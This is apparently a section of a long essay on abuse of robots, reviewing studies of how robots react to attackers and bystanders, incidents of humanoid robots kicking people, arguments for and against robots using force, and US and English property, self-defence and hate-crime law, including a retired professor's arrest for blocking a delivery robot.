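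Twenty-three children aged seven to nine each had four six-minute sessions with a robot. It showed no anger in one session and a different kind of anger in each of the others. Different hats and name tags made it look like four robots. A student secretly working with the researchers showed each child how to block the robot, then sat in a corner and left the child free to continue.

Nishiwaki and colleagues found that children blocked the calm robot 4.65 times on average and the furious one 2.91 times, a reduction of 37 per cent. Quiet anger and scolding had no significant effect on how often children blocked it. None of the three behaviours significantly reduced the total time children spent blocking the robot, partly because a few children were undeterred and blocked it for very long periods. Fury therefore seems to have deterred the less determined children but not the ones a robot most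 needs to stop.

Interviews with the children help explain the mixed result. Nine described the furious robot as scary, which may be why it worked, although seven said the same of the scolding one. Thirteen said they were curious about the robots' behaviour or amused by it. One found the robot "a little amusing" when it got angry. Another felt sorry for it but said they "give priority to curiosity". The furious robot also seemed less intelligent than the calm one, so a robot that acts furious might lose any protection that comes from seeming intelligent.

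An adult taught the children to block a robot, and they were then alone with it. Nobody hit it. But a group of teenagers might find a furious robot very entertaining.

Nishiwaki and colleagues also discuss whether a robot should be allowed to get angry at people. The main argument in favour is that tolerating abuse of robots could make people more willing to mistreat each other, so parents and teachers at a school with a bullying problem might accept a little robot anger. People also accept that a dog will get angry if someone keeps poking it. One argument against is that a company could instead teach people not to abuse robots and never let a machine frighten a child. It's also unclear who would be responsible if a robot did frighten a child. The researchers don't settle the matter, but they recommend that a real robot get angry more slowly than theirs, and only after polite requests and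 any other promising methods have failed.

That seems right for schools, where adults can agree to it beforehand. On a public pavement, a robot often can't tell whether a child in its way is blocking it for fun or is lost, and the parents haven't agreed to anything.

### Going quiet and making noise

A robot can also discourage abuse by no longer being fun to play with. Shelly, a tortoise robot that Hyunjin Ku and colleagues presented in 2018, withdraws into its shell when children abuse it, which pauses their game. Nishiwaki and colleagues note that hiding, like escaping, tends to reduce abuse but interrupts the robot's work.

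A toy robot loses little by pausing when children hit it, because its work is playing with them, and children who want the game to continue have a reason to stop hitting. The pause has to be long enough for them to connect it with what they did, but if it is too long, they may conclude that the robot is broken and either leave or hit it harder. Pausing is unlikely to protect a delivery robot from a vandal, who doesn't care whether the delivery arrives and may even want the robot to stop.

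Withdrawal can also offend people. The church robot that Blair and colleagues observed provoked a sexist insult when it ended a conversation. Shelly's withdrawal is easier to understand because people know why a tortoise pulls its head in. A robot that goes quiet after a kick might make the reason equally clear by displaying "Paused after impact".

An alarm draws public attention to an attack. Starship's and Coco's delivery robots can both sound one. An alarm doesn't depend on the attacker's sympathy or on anyone understanding the robot's language. It might be especially useful against thieves, who usually want to avoid attention. But attackers who film themselves want attention, and a siren would make their videos more dramatic. City residents also learn to ignore car alarms, and they might ignore robot alarms too if they went off too often. None of the studies described here tested an alarm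 on attackers or bystanders.

### Which reactions bring help

If attackers won't listen, the robot may be able to get help from bystanders. *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Cozmo, a small toy robot that expresses emotions through its face, movements and wordless sounds. Each of the 48 participants sat at a table with the robot and a 24-year-old man pretending to be another participant. The two people took turns being tested on some Braille letters they had studied.

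The man deliberately gave wrong answers and blamed the robot. He began by calling it a "stupid toy", then lifted it, pushed its head down, shook it and knocked it over. One-third of the robots ignored this. Another third looked sad, then dropped their heads and shut down for 15 seconds. The rest reacted sadly at first and angrily once the abuse became physical. Half of the robots in each group had also shown empathy earlier, by looking happy when people answered correctly and sad when they didn't. The experiment therefore had six versions, with eight people in each.

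Forty-five of the 48 people put the robot back on its wheels, and 38 did so in front of the man who had knocked it over, after seven seconds on average. The robot's reaction did not significantly affect how many people righted it or how quickly. So many people helped in every group that one reaction had little room to do better than another.

The shutdown did change how people felt. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the verbal mistreatment at 6.6 when the robot shut down and about 5.1 when it ignored the abuse or reacted emotionally. They also reported more personal distress after a shutdown than after an emotional reaction. Some people found the emotional robot annoying because it kept making angry noises. Tan and colleagues suggest that an angry robot may also look able to defend itself.

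The results for empathy are mixed. Seventeen of the 24 people with an empathetic robot said they had intervened, compared with 10 of the 24 with an indifferent one. But on video, only four people moved the empathetic robot during the task, while 12 moved the indifferent one. The researchers suspect that people felt freer to move a robot that had no obvious part in the task.

No participant told the man outright to stop. Just over half made a discouraging comment, such as asking why he was angry. Others thought it wasn't their place to tell a stranger how to treat an object, and one feared being judged for caring about a robot. Nineteen people who said they had not intervened had picked the robot up, so they evidently saw this as tidying rather than taking sides.

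This should encourage delivery companies, because a fallen robot needs someone to lift it more than it needs someone to argue for it. People also gave practical reasons for helping. Some wanted the robot to work or the table to be tidy, and one said, "I don't have robot repair money." A plain robot could appeal to such motives without pretending to be sad, using a display that reads "Please stand me up so I can finish this delivery".

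However, Cozmo fits in the palm of a hand and takes only a second to lift. The man had finished with it and posed no threat to the participants. Helping a 35-kilogram robot while three men are still kicking it would be harder and more dangerous. Bystanders may also be slower to help a large robot, as the experiment by Lucas and colleagues suggested.

### Other robots as witnesses

At Yale University, Joe Connolly and colleagues tested whether other robots could encourage people to step in. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* describes the experiment. Each participant built structures from wooden blocks with three Cozmo robots and a researcher posing as another participant. The robot marked in yellow made mistakes, and the researcher called it stupid, pushed its head down, shook it, and threw it across the table. Each time, the yellow robot looked sad and shut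 down for ten seconds. The other two robots did nothing in one condition, and in the other they turned towards it and looked sad too.

People were more likely to intervene when the other robots looked sad. The team counted both strong interventions, such as blocking the researcher or saying "Don't do that", and weak ones, such as checking that the robot was all right. The article reports why 13 people didn't intervene. Nine of them had been with the robots that did nothing. Six thought that the robot had no feelings or wouldn't break, five felt shy, scared or uncomfortable about confronting the researcher, and two were afraid of disrupting the task.

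The sad robots did not make people feel more empathy for the yellow one or see its treatment as more abusive. This does not fit well with the original theory that the robots' sadness would spread to the person and lead them to act. The team offers three other explanations. People may have felt empathy without noticing it, or the sadness may have made the researcher seem like an outsider to the group. Or the indifferent robots may have caused the difference by making it seem normal to do nothing.

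When the robots looked sad, a researcher pointed out that they "looked sad for him". A simpler possibility is that this remark might have prompted some people to act, whatever the robots did, because it showed them that somebody had noticed the abuse and minded. Comparing sad robots with and without the remark could test this.

Marynel Vázquez, who worked on both bystander studies, advises designers to have a mistreated robot express sadness and shut down for a few seconds. The advice is reasonable, but the studies don't fully support it. In the earlier experiment, the shutdown upset people but didn't lead them to help more. In the Yale experiment, the abused robot shut down in both conditions, so it couldn't show whether shutting down made a difference.

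In a pilot version of the Yale experiment, the robot accidentally destroyed a structure that the two people had built. After seeing the researcher mistreat the robot, one participant mildly mistreated it too. Designers shouldn't count on people to help a robot that has just hurt them or damaged their work.

Delivery robots usually travel alone, so another robot would rarely be nearby to show sadness when one is attacked. The method better suits robots that wait together outside a restaurant or work together in a warehouse. But three robots showing distress could also attract a crowd that wants to hit a second one to see what happens.

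### Looks, moral values and anger

A robot's looks may affect whether people want to protect it. In *This robot stinks!*, Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues (2017) had 80 people work in small groups with either a Nao robot or a laptop that displayed a similar face. The machine recorded some of the group's answers wrongly, and in half of the groups a man working for the researchers insulted it. People saw more mistreatment and felt more sympathy when the target was the robot. The difference in perceived mistreatment appeared when the researchers gave people a definition of mistreatment and a seven-point scale, but it fell just short of statistical significance when people answered yes or no.

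Two papers led by Fan Yang of the University of South Carolina compare three robots. In both, 201 people each watched one of three videos, all about 35 seconds long. The first shows a person pulling the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. The second shows people kicking and pushing over a two-legged robot, and the third shows the same treatment of a Unitree humanoid. Both papers report the same average age and the same numbers of men and women, so they almost certainly describe the same participants and should count as one experiment.

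In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), viewers reported more anger about the two-legged robot (4.2 on average) and the humanoid (4.1) than about the spider (3.0). They also reported more guilt about the two-legged robot than about the spider. According to the abstract, they reported more guilt about the humanoid than about the spider too, but the detailed results show that this difference could easily be due to chance.

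Software that analysed viewers' faces through their webcams detected the most anger among those who watched the two-legged robot, which viewers also rated the eeriest. The researchers conclude that an uncanny appearance can strengthen the wish to protect a robot, which is surprising because people usually avoid things that make them uneasy. The evidence is weak, however. Even for the two-legged robot, the software counted an average of only 0.42 angry expressions per person, so a few expressive viewers could have produced the result.

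Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, also measured how much more each person valued care and fairness than loyalty, authority and purity. They divided the participants into a more progressive half and a more traditional half. The effect of the robot's type did not differ significantly between the two groups, and both were angrier about the robots with two legs.

Viewers' values mattered more in how they explained their reactions. After watching either of the two-legged machines, traditional viewers tended to criticise the attackers' character. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" About 40 per cent of traditional viewers supported some kind of protection for robots. Progressive viewers condemned the attackers more strongly, and many said robots should have protection if they became sentient or joined people's households. Both groups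 showed much less concern for the spider, which they mostly regarded as somebody's property.

How people treated the robots may explain these results better than the robots' bodies do. The attackers laughed as they kicked the two-legged robots, whereas pulling legs off a spider robot can look like engineering. One viewer called it "excellent training on how a robot can still function despite damage." To separate the two explanations, a study would need to show viewers a spider robot being kicked by laughing people and a humanoid being calmly taken apart.

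Videos let researchers show hundreds of people exactly the same attack, even one too destructive or dangerous to stage. Researchers can then learn which robots look like victims and which words people use to condemn an attack. But viewers' anger is weak evidence that they would step in on the street, because nobody watching a video has to decide whether to miss a bus, confront a stranger or risk a punch. In Tan's experiment, people rated the physical mistreatment at nearly 6 out of 7, yet nobody directly told the man beside them to stop.

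### Should robots pretend to be in pain?

The disagreement is sharpest over robots that whimper, tremble or beg. Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, asked people to shake a robot. According to heise online's *Study*, they were quite willing to shake it again if it showed no emotion, but not if it made pitiful sounds. In another test, people could put off a boring task for as long as they kept shaking the robot. Most were happy to shake a silent one, but chose the boring task once it sounded miserable. The article suggests that a few snivelling sounds might also protect delivery robots.

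Nishiwaki and colleagues, however, report that trying to provoke pity doesn't seem to work well. They also mention an anecdote from earlier researchers, in which boys were sometimes aggressive toward a social robot. Angry expressions helped, but other emotional expressions tended to make things worse. In Bartneck and Hu's shock experiment, the robot begged people to stop, but all 20 participants continued to the maximum voltage.

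These results may differ because the people wanted different things. Wieringa's participants shook the robot because a researcher had asked them to, and most had nothing against it. The whimper gave them a reason to stop, and the boring task gave them an alternative. In Bartneck and Hu's experiment, the experimenter kept urging people on. Someone who attacks a robot on the street has chosen to, and may want it to react this way. Simulated pain would then work best on people who are reluctant or careless, such as a man leaning on a robot without thinking, and would be least likely to stop deliberate attackers, who do the most damage.

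Wieringa has a different objection, that simulated pain could work too well. She compares robots that use it to the Tamagotchi, a 1990s virtual pet that "died" if its owner neglected it. A company could sell a robot that needs feeding and charge for the food. A delivery firm could have its robot whimper on the doorstep until the customer added a tip. Wieringa and her colleagues want governments to regulate whether and when robots and chatbots may fake emotions. She opposes a complete ban because emotional robots could be useful, for example in therapy.

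One possible rule would allow a robot to simulate pain only when somebody is damaging it, and never in connection with a sale. But a robot's sensors can mistake a hug for an attack, so it would sometimes cry when a toddler hugged it. People who often heard robots fake pain might also stop believing any robot that complained. That would do no harm while robots feel nothing, but if a robot ever did feel pain, people might ignore it.

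"I don't like being damaged" is a mild version of the same pretence, because it is false if the robot dislikes nothing. "You are damaging this robot" is true and gives the attacker nearly the same information. Designers have little reason to choose the false sentence unless a trial shows that it prevents more damage, and in Layer and Pollmann's own tests a factual warning worked about as well.

### A graded order of responses

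The steps below start with the mildest. A robot should move to the next step only if the behaviour gets worse or the previous step fails, but it can go straight to the operator or the alarm if somebody is in danger.

| Response | When it is justified | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A short sign asking people to leave the robot room | At all times | Stated intentions in virtual reality, but no street trial |
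| 2. Giving way, with one polite request | Somebody keeps blocking the robot | Observed in public, with poor results among children in Osaka and passers-by in New Zealand |
| 3. Stopping and going quiet for a few seconds | Somebody handles the robot roughly, and it is in a safe place to stop | Hiding seems to reduce abuse. In a laboratory, a shutdown upset onlookers but brought no extra help |
| 4. One factual warning | Somebody clearly hits or kicks the robot | User tests without published figures, and no street trial |
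| 5. Calling an operator, who speaks through the robot | The blows are repeated or forceful | User tests of the announcement only, without published figures |
| 6. An alarm | The attack continues, somebody is carrying the robot away, or a person is in danger | Companies use alarms, but none of these studies tested one |

Most alarms from a robot's detectors will be false, so the robot goes quiet for a few seconds before it gives any warning. An innocent person will merely be puzzled by the silence, but a warning that mentions vandalism would accuse them. The siren comes last because it disturbs the whole street.

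The list leaves out furious anger. A robot could use it between the polite request and the warning in a school that has agreed to it, but the only good evidence comes from 23 children in a laboratory. The list also leaves out simulated pain, because it seems least likely to stop determined attackers and is the easiest response to misuse. If an attack continues despite the alarm, the only choices left are to accept the damage or use force.

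A large delivery company could supply most of the missing evidence by randomly choosing how each robot responds to a first kick. Suppose attackers kick a silent robot a second time in 60 per cent of cases, and a warning would reduce this to 40 per cent. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, the company would need about 94 attacks for each response. At one attack per 1,000 trips, testing both responses would take about 188,000 trips. A fleet making 20,000 trips a day would finish in under ten days, but a start-up with a dozen robots each making ten trips a day would need more than four years.

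## Whether a robot may use force to protect itself

In early September 2026, millions of people watched a video in which a humanoid robot appears to kick at a man who has just pushed it. The robot, Syoma, gave customers technical advice at Volga Store 64, an electronics shop in the Russian city of Saratov. According to Guevara's *Robot in Russian Store Kicks Back After Being Pushed* (2026), a man in black tried to shake Syoma's hand and pushed it when it didn't respond. Syoma took a fighting stance and kicked, and staff switched it off. The man dodged the kick, according to 新京报's *俄罗斯一机器人遭顾客推搡，俄机器人飞踢顾客被质疑为摆拍* (2026). One viewer commented that the customer had pushed first and the robot had defended itself.

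The video doesn't show why Syoma kicked. The shop joked that the robot had "lost control" and was having "an emotional reset", but gave no cause. *¿Se «emberracaron» las máquinas?* (SoloDuque, 2026) suggests that the robot may have been trying to regain its balance. But *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (Monitor, 2026) reports a delay of a few seconds between the push and the reaction, and by then a robot would normally have steadied itself or fallen. It also wouldn't need a fighting stance to stay upright.

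Someone may have been operating the robot by remote control. *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* (Ameesha S, 2026) points out that the footage alone doesn't establish that the robot retaliated on its own. The shop may also have staged the scene as an advertisement. It published the video itself, and *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине* (Jin, 2026) notes that a woman behind the counter hardly seemed worried.

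*Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, treats the event as an attack and infers from the robot's humanoid form and behaviour that it was at least partly autonomous. That is poor evidence of autonomy, because a remote-controlled humanoid would look and move the same way. The robot's control logs could show what caused the kick. Until somebody publishes them, a stunt or a remote-controlled kick seems more likely than a balance reflex, and the evidence does not support citing Syoma as a robot that defended itself.

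Humanoids can hurt people even when they aren't defending themselves. In February 2026, Futurism reported that a man got a bloody nose after he tried to stop a Unitree G1 from tipping over. The person who shared the video said the robot had kicked the man while trying to get up. Another G1 kicked an engineer while it was copying a person's movements, according to the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025).

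### How people judge a victim that hits back

People seem to judge a robot that hits back more harshly than a human who does the same. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, tested this with footage from Corridor Digital, a special-effects company that had filmed people bullying an actor and then replaced him with a computer-generated copy of the Atlas humanoid. This gave the researchers a human and a robot version of the same scenes. They cut each version into 14 clips of abuse, from insults to gunfire, and two clips in which the victim fights back, first by pulling a hockey stick out of a bully's hands and throwing it down, and later by hitting and kicking the bullies.

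Bartneck and Keijsers recruited 166 people online and excluded 39 who had seen the footage before or found it unrealistic. That left 127 participants, of whom 59 watched the human and 68 watched the robot. Participants rated each action from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("required"), where 3 meant "frowned upon" and 4 meant "discretionary".

| Behaviour | Average rating, human victim | Average rating, robot victim |
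|---|---|---|
| Bullies abuse the victim | 2.40 | 2.53 |
| The victim fights back | 3.74 | 2.99 |

The gap of 0.13 in the ratings of abuse could easily be due to chance. This doesn't prove that people see the two kinds of abuse as equally bad, because the results are also compatible with people finding abuse of the robot about a third of a point more acceptable. The gap of 0.75 in the ratings of fighting back is much harder to explain by chance (p = 0.003).

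Participants also saw the robot's blows as more abusive than the human's identical blows, and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in acceptability. It is only a limited explanation, though, because calling an act abusive is close to calling it unacceptable. Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people want to protect robots from harm without giving them a right of self-defence, as many people do with animals. They also suggest that people expect robots to be more rational than humans, or have learned from fiction to see robots as a threat.

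All participants saw 14 clips of abuse before the victim fought back. They might have been even less forgiving of a robot that kicked someone after a single push. Popular opinion can't settle whether a robot may use force, but a company whose robot hits a customer should expect little sympathy, even if the customer attacked first.

### The case for force

In this section, force means pushing, grabbing or striking a person. A robot that locks its wheels or its lid is resisting an attacker without using force. People could defend a robot's use of force as a deterrent, or as a way to protect cargo, people or the robot's own interests.

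Some attackers would leave a robot alone if they expected it to hit them. But the three men in Sacramento who slammed a delivery robot on the pavement were filming themselves. If the robot had hit them, they might have left, but they would also have had a more exciting video, and imitators might have gone looking for robots to fight. To deter attackers, a company would also have to tell the public that its robots hit back, and that would frighten far more pedestrians than vandals.

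**Protecting cargo or people.** A stolen meal costs the company a refund, which is no reason to hurt a thief. Protecting a passenger is a much better reason to use force. When two men smashed a Waymo in San Francisco in May 2026 with someone inside, driving away might have been justified even if it bruised the man who reportedly grabbed the bumper. A human driver in the same danger might well have done so. But a car can kill someone who slips under it, so a remote operator who can see all round the car should make the decision, and should choose to drive away only if the passenger is in serious danger and there is no gentler way out. This argument would not apply to an empty car.

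**The robot's own interests.** Suppose a future household robot can suffer as much as a dog can, and a drunken guest holds a lit cigarette against its arm. Many people would forgive a dog for biting him, and it's hard to see why the robot should have no right to push his hand away. But even people may use only as much force as they need, and the robot might not need any if it could leave the room or turn off its pain. The comparison with the dog is the best argument for letting a robot use force for its own sake, but it depends on the robot really feeling pain. A maker who wasn't sure could let the robot walk away from people who hurt it, which would protect the robot if it does feel pain and wouldn't endanger the guest if it doesn't.

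### The case against force

A robot that is allowed to use force could misread a situation and hit someone innocent. When Jag Gonzalez set a fallen delivery robot upright in Los Angeles, for example, such a robot might have mistaken his help for an attack and hit him. Better detectors would reduce these mistakes but not eliminate them. In the earlier example, even if the robot acted only when two independent detectors agreed, nearly a quarter of the people it hit would be innocent.

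When the man in Saratov pushed Syoma's shoulder, the robot might at worst have fallen over and needed repairs, but a kick from a metal leg can permanently injure a person's knee or eye. People often have to defend themselves before they know how dangerous an attacker is, because they could die if they wait. This reason doesn't apply to a robot that feels nothing, and its owner can accept the risk of damage while it waits.

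In Osaka, a child pounded a robot's head with a bottle. A blow strong enough to stop a grown man could seriously injure a child. A sensible adult would take the bottle away instead of hitting back, but a robot that tried this might crush the child's fingers. A rule against using force on anyone below a certain height wouldn't solve the problem, because robots misjudge heights and short adults can be frail.

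**A person's body matters more than property.** Suppose the Uber Eats robot that somebody kicked over in Philadelphia could have avoided $300 in repairs by shoving its attacker away. If one in 200 people shoved this way fell badly and needed $100,000 of treatment, injuries would cost an average of $500 per shove. Using force would be a bad choice even for an owner who cared only about money, and most people think a broken hip matters more than the cost of treating it.

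The objections to using force are much stronger for the robots now on the street. *Should Robots Be Outfitted with Self-Defense?* (Delgado, 2016) recommended self-defence that hurts nobody. The Knightscope K5, for example, could let out a high-pitched screech when people surrounded it, or stop moving until they lost interest. Spoken warnings are also harmless. But a robot with harmless defences can still be dangerous in other ways. In July 2016, a security robot rolled over a child in a shopping mall.

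### Asimov's ranking

In his story "Runaround" (1942), Isaac Asimov set out Three Laws of Robotics that put human safety above a robot's self-protection. The Third Law requires a robot to protect itself, but only when this doesn't conflict with the First Law, which forbids harming people, or the Second, which requires obeying them.

The plot is about how much weight the Third Law should have. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot, Speedy, to fetch selenium they need to survive. Speedy is expensive, so its makers have strengthened its Third Law, and one of the engineers gave the order casually. Near the selenium, the danger repels Speedy as strongly as the order attracts it, and it runs in circles. One of the men then puts himself in danger, so that the First Law overrides everything else and Speedy comes to save him. A company that tuned its robots to protect themselves because they were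 expensive would repeat the mistake of Speedy's makers, and pedestrians might be hurt as a result.

Asimov's First Law would have ruled out Syoma's kick, however expensive the robot was. Ranking obedience above self-protection is harder to defend, because it lets the bullies in "The Bicentennial Man" order Andrew to take himself apart. Designers can instead have a robot obey any stranger who tells it to stop but ignore strangers who tell it to damage itself. The laws were written for stories and don't work as a specification, because a real robot can't reliably predict which of its movements will hurt someone.

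### When people need protection from the robot

Sometimes the person needs defending from the robot. A Kiwibot with a smiling face on its screen kept bumping into Ilia Shumailov near the Berkeley campus. Anderson and Shumailov write that he had to fight down the urge to defend himself and had no way to tell the robot he felt threatened. They describe tipping a delivery robot onto its side as a common form of defence or protest, and take this as a sign that other people have had similar experiences. The inference is shaky, since people also tip robots over for fun. But some of the people whom companies record as vandals may have been trying to get away from a robot.

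Anderson and Shumailov suggest a law that would require drones to back off when someone signals that a drone is intruding on their property, privacy or personal space. They also discuss giving robots a visible number, like a car's number plate, so that people can report a particular machine instead of kicking it.

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and describes children standing near it without clear barriers. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that the robot weighs about 70 pounds and that its joints can produce more than 100 newton-metres of torque. The boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt. The cause of the kick is unknown. RT en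 Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) reports that the boy's parents said staff were controlling the robot and did not help him afterwards.

In a later, more serious case, a Unitree humanoid giving a martial arts demonstration at a science museum in Hubei kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). Such accidents could become more common as humanoids spread. In *When a Robot Kicks a Child*, Nisevic and Ge (2026) estimate that about 16,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 and expect the cumulative total to pass 100,000 by 2027.

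If the boy's father had run up and shoved the robot away from his son, its sensors would have registered a hard push from an adult, as they would in an attack. A robot programmed to kick when pushed would have kicked him. Even a robot that braced itself or held its position would have made the rescue harder.

A frightened person must therefore be able to stop a robot without first proving that the robot is at fault, and no anti-vandal feature should be able to override the stop command. In addition to a stop button, the robot should respond to a raised hand or a shouted "stop" from a few metres away, because a person can't safely reach for a button on a humanoid that is kicking. Staff at a show should also have a remote switch.

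The robot's next action depends on its body. A delivery robot can brake, and back away if it is touching someone. A humanoid should end its current movement, lower its arms and stand still, because cutting its power could drop 30 kilograms or more of metal on the person who asked it to stop. The robot should start again only after the person has moved away or an operator has checked the scene.

Thieves and pranksters will misuse the stop command, but a locked lid and an operator can still protect the food. If a robot could suffer, a tormentor might use the same command to hold it still. Its makers would then need to design it to alert a human whenever somebody stopped it, and let it retreat slowly, without touching anyone, instead of freezing.

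### What the law allows a device to do

The best-known American case on defending property with a device is *Katko v. Briney* (1971). A couple had set up a shotgun inside an unoccupied farmhouse to fire when somebody opened a bedroom door. It badly wounded Marvin Katko in the leg when he broke in to take old bottles and jars. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld a jury's award of $30,000 to him, although he was a trespasser and a thief. The court reasoned that owners can't use a mechanical device to do what the law would forbid them to do in person, and that human safety outweighs property rights. A delivery company that built a robot to seriously injure vandals would face the same objection.

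In Pennsylvania, where the Philadelphia robots operate, section 507 of the Crimes Code limits when an owner can justify using a device to protect property. The device must not be designed to cause death or serious bodily injury, and the owner must not know that it creates a substantial risk of either. Its use must also be reasonable in the circumstances as the owner believes them to be. Finally, the device must be of a type that people customarily use for this purpose, or the owner must take reasonable care to warn likely intruders.

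A loud alarm on a delivery robot would probably satisfy these conditions, but a mechanical arm that shoved people towards traffic would not, because the danger is obvious. A gentle push is a less clear case, and a company would be unwise to rely on the section, which refers to protecting property from "entry or trespass" and so fits a fence better than a robot on a public pavement. The defence would belong to the people who built or deployed the robot, since the code has no category for a machine that defends itself.

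A pedestrian in Shumailov's position would have a different defence in Pennsylvania. Section 503 of the same code can justify an otherwise criminal act if the person believes it is necessary to avoid harm to themselves or someone else, and that harm is greater than the one the law is trying to prevent. A father who wrecked a humanoid to stop it kicking his son would have a strong case. The defence would be weaker for someone who wrecked a delivery robot because it nudged their shin, especially if they could have stepped aside or pressed a stop button.

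## What the law protects, and whether attacks on robots should count as hate crimes

Someone who wrecks a robot without a good excuse, such as rescuing a child from it, commits much the same crime as someone who wrecks a parked car. A court will ask who owned the robot, how much the damage cost and whether the attacker meant to do it. Hatred of robots doesn't change the charge, although a judge may consider the attacker's motive at sentencing.

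### Robots as property

In Pennsylvania, the usual charge for damaging a robot is criminal mischief, under section 3304 of the state's Crimes Code. The grade of the offence depends mainly on the owner's loss. Intentionally doing $300 of damage to a delivery robot is normally a summary offence, the least serious kind, while destroying a $10,000 robot is a felony.

In England, the Criminal Damage Act 1971 makes it a crime to destroy or damage someone else's property, intentionally or recklessly, without lawful excuse. The damage doesn't have to be permanent. In 1986 a court upheld the convictions of peace campaigners who had painted a pavement with water-soluble paint, because the council had to pay to clean it. Whoever sprayed "off our streets" on two Starship robots in Sheffield could therefore be guilty even if the paint washed off.

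People who block a robot may not damage anything, which makes them harder to prosecute or sue. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American civil law, an owner can sue someone who interferes with a movable object if the interference harms it or deprives the owner of its use for a substantial time. Blocking a delivery robot for a few minutes probably wouldn't count. A campaign that stopped a fleet for days might, and the company could also ask a court to order the campaigners to stop.

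### Why hate crime law does not reach robots

Pennsylvania's hate crime law is section 2710 of the same code, on "ethnic intimidation". It applies to people who commit certain crimes, including criminal mischief, out of hatred towards the race, colour, religion or national origin of an individual or group. The resulting offence is one grade more serious than the original crime.

| Owner's loss from intentional damage | Grade of criminal mischief | Longest sentence | Longest sentence for ethnic intimidation |
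|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 | Summary offence | 90 days | 1 year |
| Over $500 | Third-degree misdemeanour | 1 year | 2 years |
| Over $1,000 | Second-degree misdemeanour | 2 years | 5 years |
| Over $5,000 | Third-degree felony | 7 years | 10 years |

The list of characteristics does not include being a machine. Adding it would still not cover robots, because Pennsylvania law defines an "individual" as a natural person.

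British law is similar. Under section 28 of the Crime and Disorder Act 1998, an offence is racially or religiously aggravated if the offender shows hostility to the victim for belonging to a racial or religious group, or acts at least partly out of hostility to such a group. Section 30 raises the maximum sentence for criminal damage from 10 years to 14 if the offence is aggravated in this way. When the offender shows hostility while damaging property, the section treats the property's owner as the victim.

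Suppose a man smashes a delivery robot because he believes immigrants are steering it remotely. He could be guilty under both laws, even if he has nothing against machines.

A legislature could extend hate crime laws to cover attacks on robots, but the usual reasons for these laws apply poorly to robots. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the US Supreme Court allowed longer sentences for bias crimes, partly because a state could reasonably think these crimes do more harm by provoking retaliation, causing victims a particular kind of distress and stirring up unrest. A robot that feels nothing suffers no distress, and other robots won't retaliate. Attacks on robots can inspire imitators, but so can ordinary vandalism, such as graffiti on trains.

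### The arrest of Carolyn Marvin

On 14 October 2026, Philadelphia police responded to a report of "criminal mischief involving a robot" in the city centre, according to Tech Times UK's *Retired Professor, 78, Arrested After Blocking Uber Eats Robot* (2026). Carolyn Marvin, a retired professor, had been standing in front of the robot for "quite a long time" when the officers approached, she told PhillyVoice (*A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months*, 2026). They asked her several times to let it finish its delivery, and arrested her when she refused. The charge was disorderly conduct rather than criminal mischief, which makes sense if all she did was stand in the way.

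*78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a radio interview in which Marvin objects to the "ruthless way that rich corporations are casting aside human workers". She also likes the conversations her protests start, and says she is careful not to block the pavement for people. She used to teach a course on freedom of expression at the University of Pennsylvania. In October she said she would block robots again and planned to fight the charge on First Amendment grounds, but no court had yet considered her argument.

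Sottile reports that she told CNN, "I was under the impression that I had more rights than the robot did." She was right, as the robot has no rights, but that doesn't settle the case in her favour. The law can protect a company's deliveries without giving rights to its machines.

Marvin may have a better defence in the wording of the offence than in the Constitution. Under section 5503 of the Crimes Code, a person commits disorderly conduct only if they intend to cause public inconvenience, annoyance or alarm, or are reckless about causing it. They must also fight or threaten, make unreasonable noise, use obscene language or gestures, or create a "hazardous or physically offensive condition" that serves no legitimate purpose. If prosecutors rely on that section, standing peacefully in front of a robot could fit only the last of these. She can reply that a stationary robot poses little hazard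 and that protest is a legitimate purpose.

Her constitutional argument is less certain. American courts strongly protect speech on public pavements, but they let governments regulate when, where and how people protest if the rules don't target a message and leave other ways to express it. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Supreme Court said that demonstrators have no right to close off a street and let through only people who agree to listen. A prosecutor could point out that Marvin can make the same case with a placard beside the robot. She could answer that nobody would notice the placard, and that she delays a machine for a few minutes while people walk past freely. A short blockade seems to deserve more tolerance than one that lasts all afternoon.

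One social media user thought she "should have destroyed the robot", Tech Times UK reports. Destroying it would have been different from what she did, because the First Amendment doesn't give anyone a right to break other people's property to make a point. The Sacramento attackers' caption about protecting the world is no defence to the damage they did. Police and companies can distinguish protest from unlawful conduct without judging anyone's opinions, by asking whether a person damaged something, threatened someone or put anyone in danger.

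A legislature that wants to stop long blockades could make it an offence to deliberately obstruct a robot after a warning. The law should exclude people who are in the way because they are slow, lost or using a wheelchair, and the penalty should not depend on the protester's views. Even with such a law, a company might do better to send the robot round the block than to seek an arrest, which can publicise the protest. Marvin had blocked robots for months before her arrest made her national news.

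### Oravec's proposal

Oravec wants people to use the terms "hate crime" and "hate incident" for some attacks on robots, and wants some future laws to use them too. She thinks the terms would be useful even where no hate crime law applies, because they would encourage people to ask what the attackers felt and wanted. She also thinks they would distinguish accidents from attacks meant to damage a robot and others like it, and remind people that such attacks can injure or kill bystanders.

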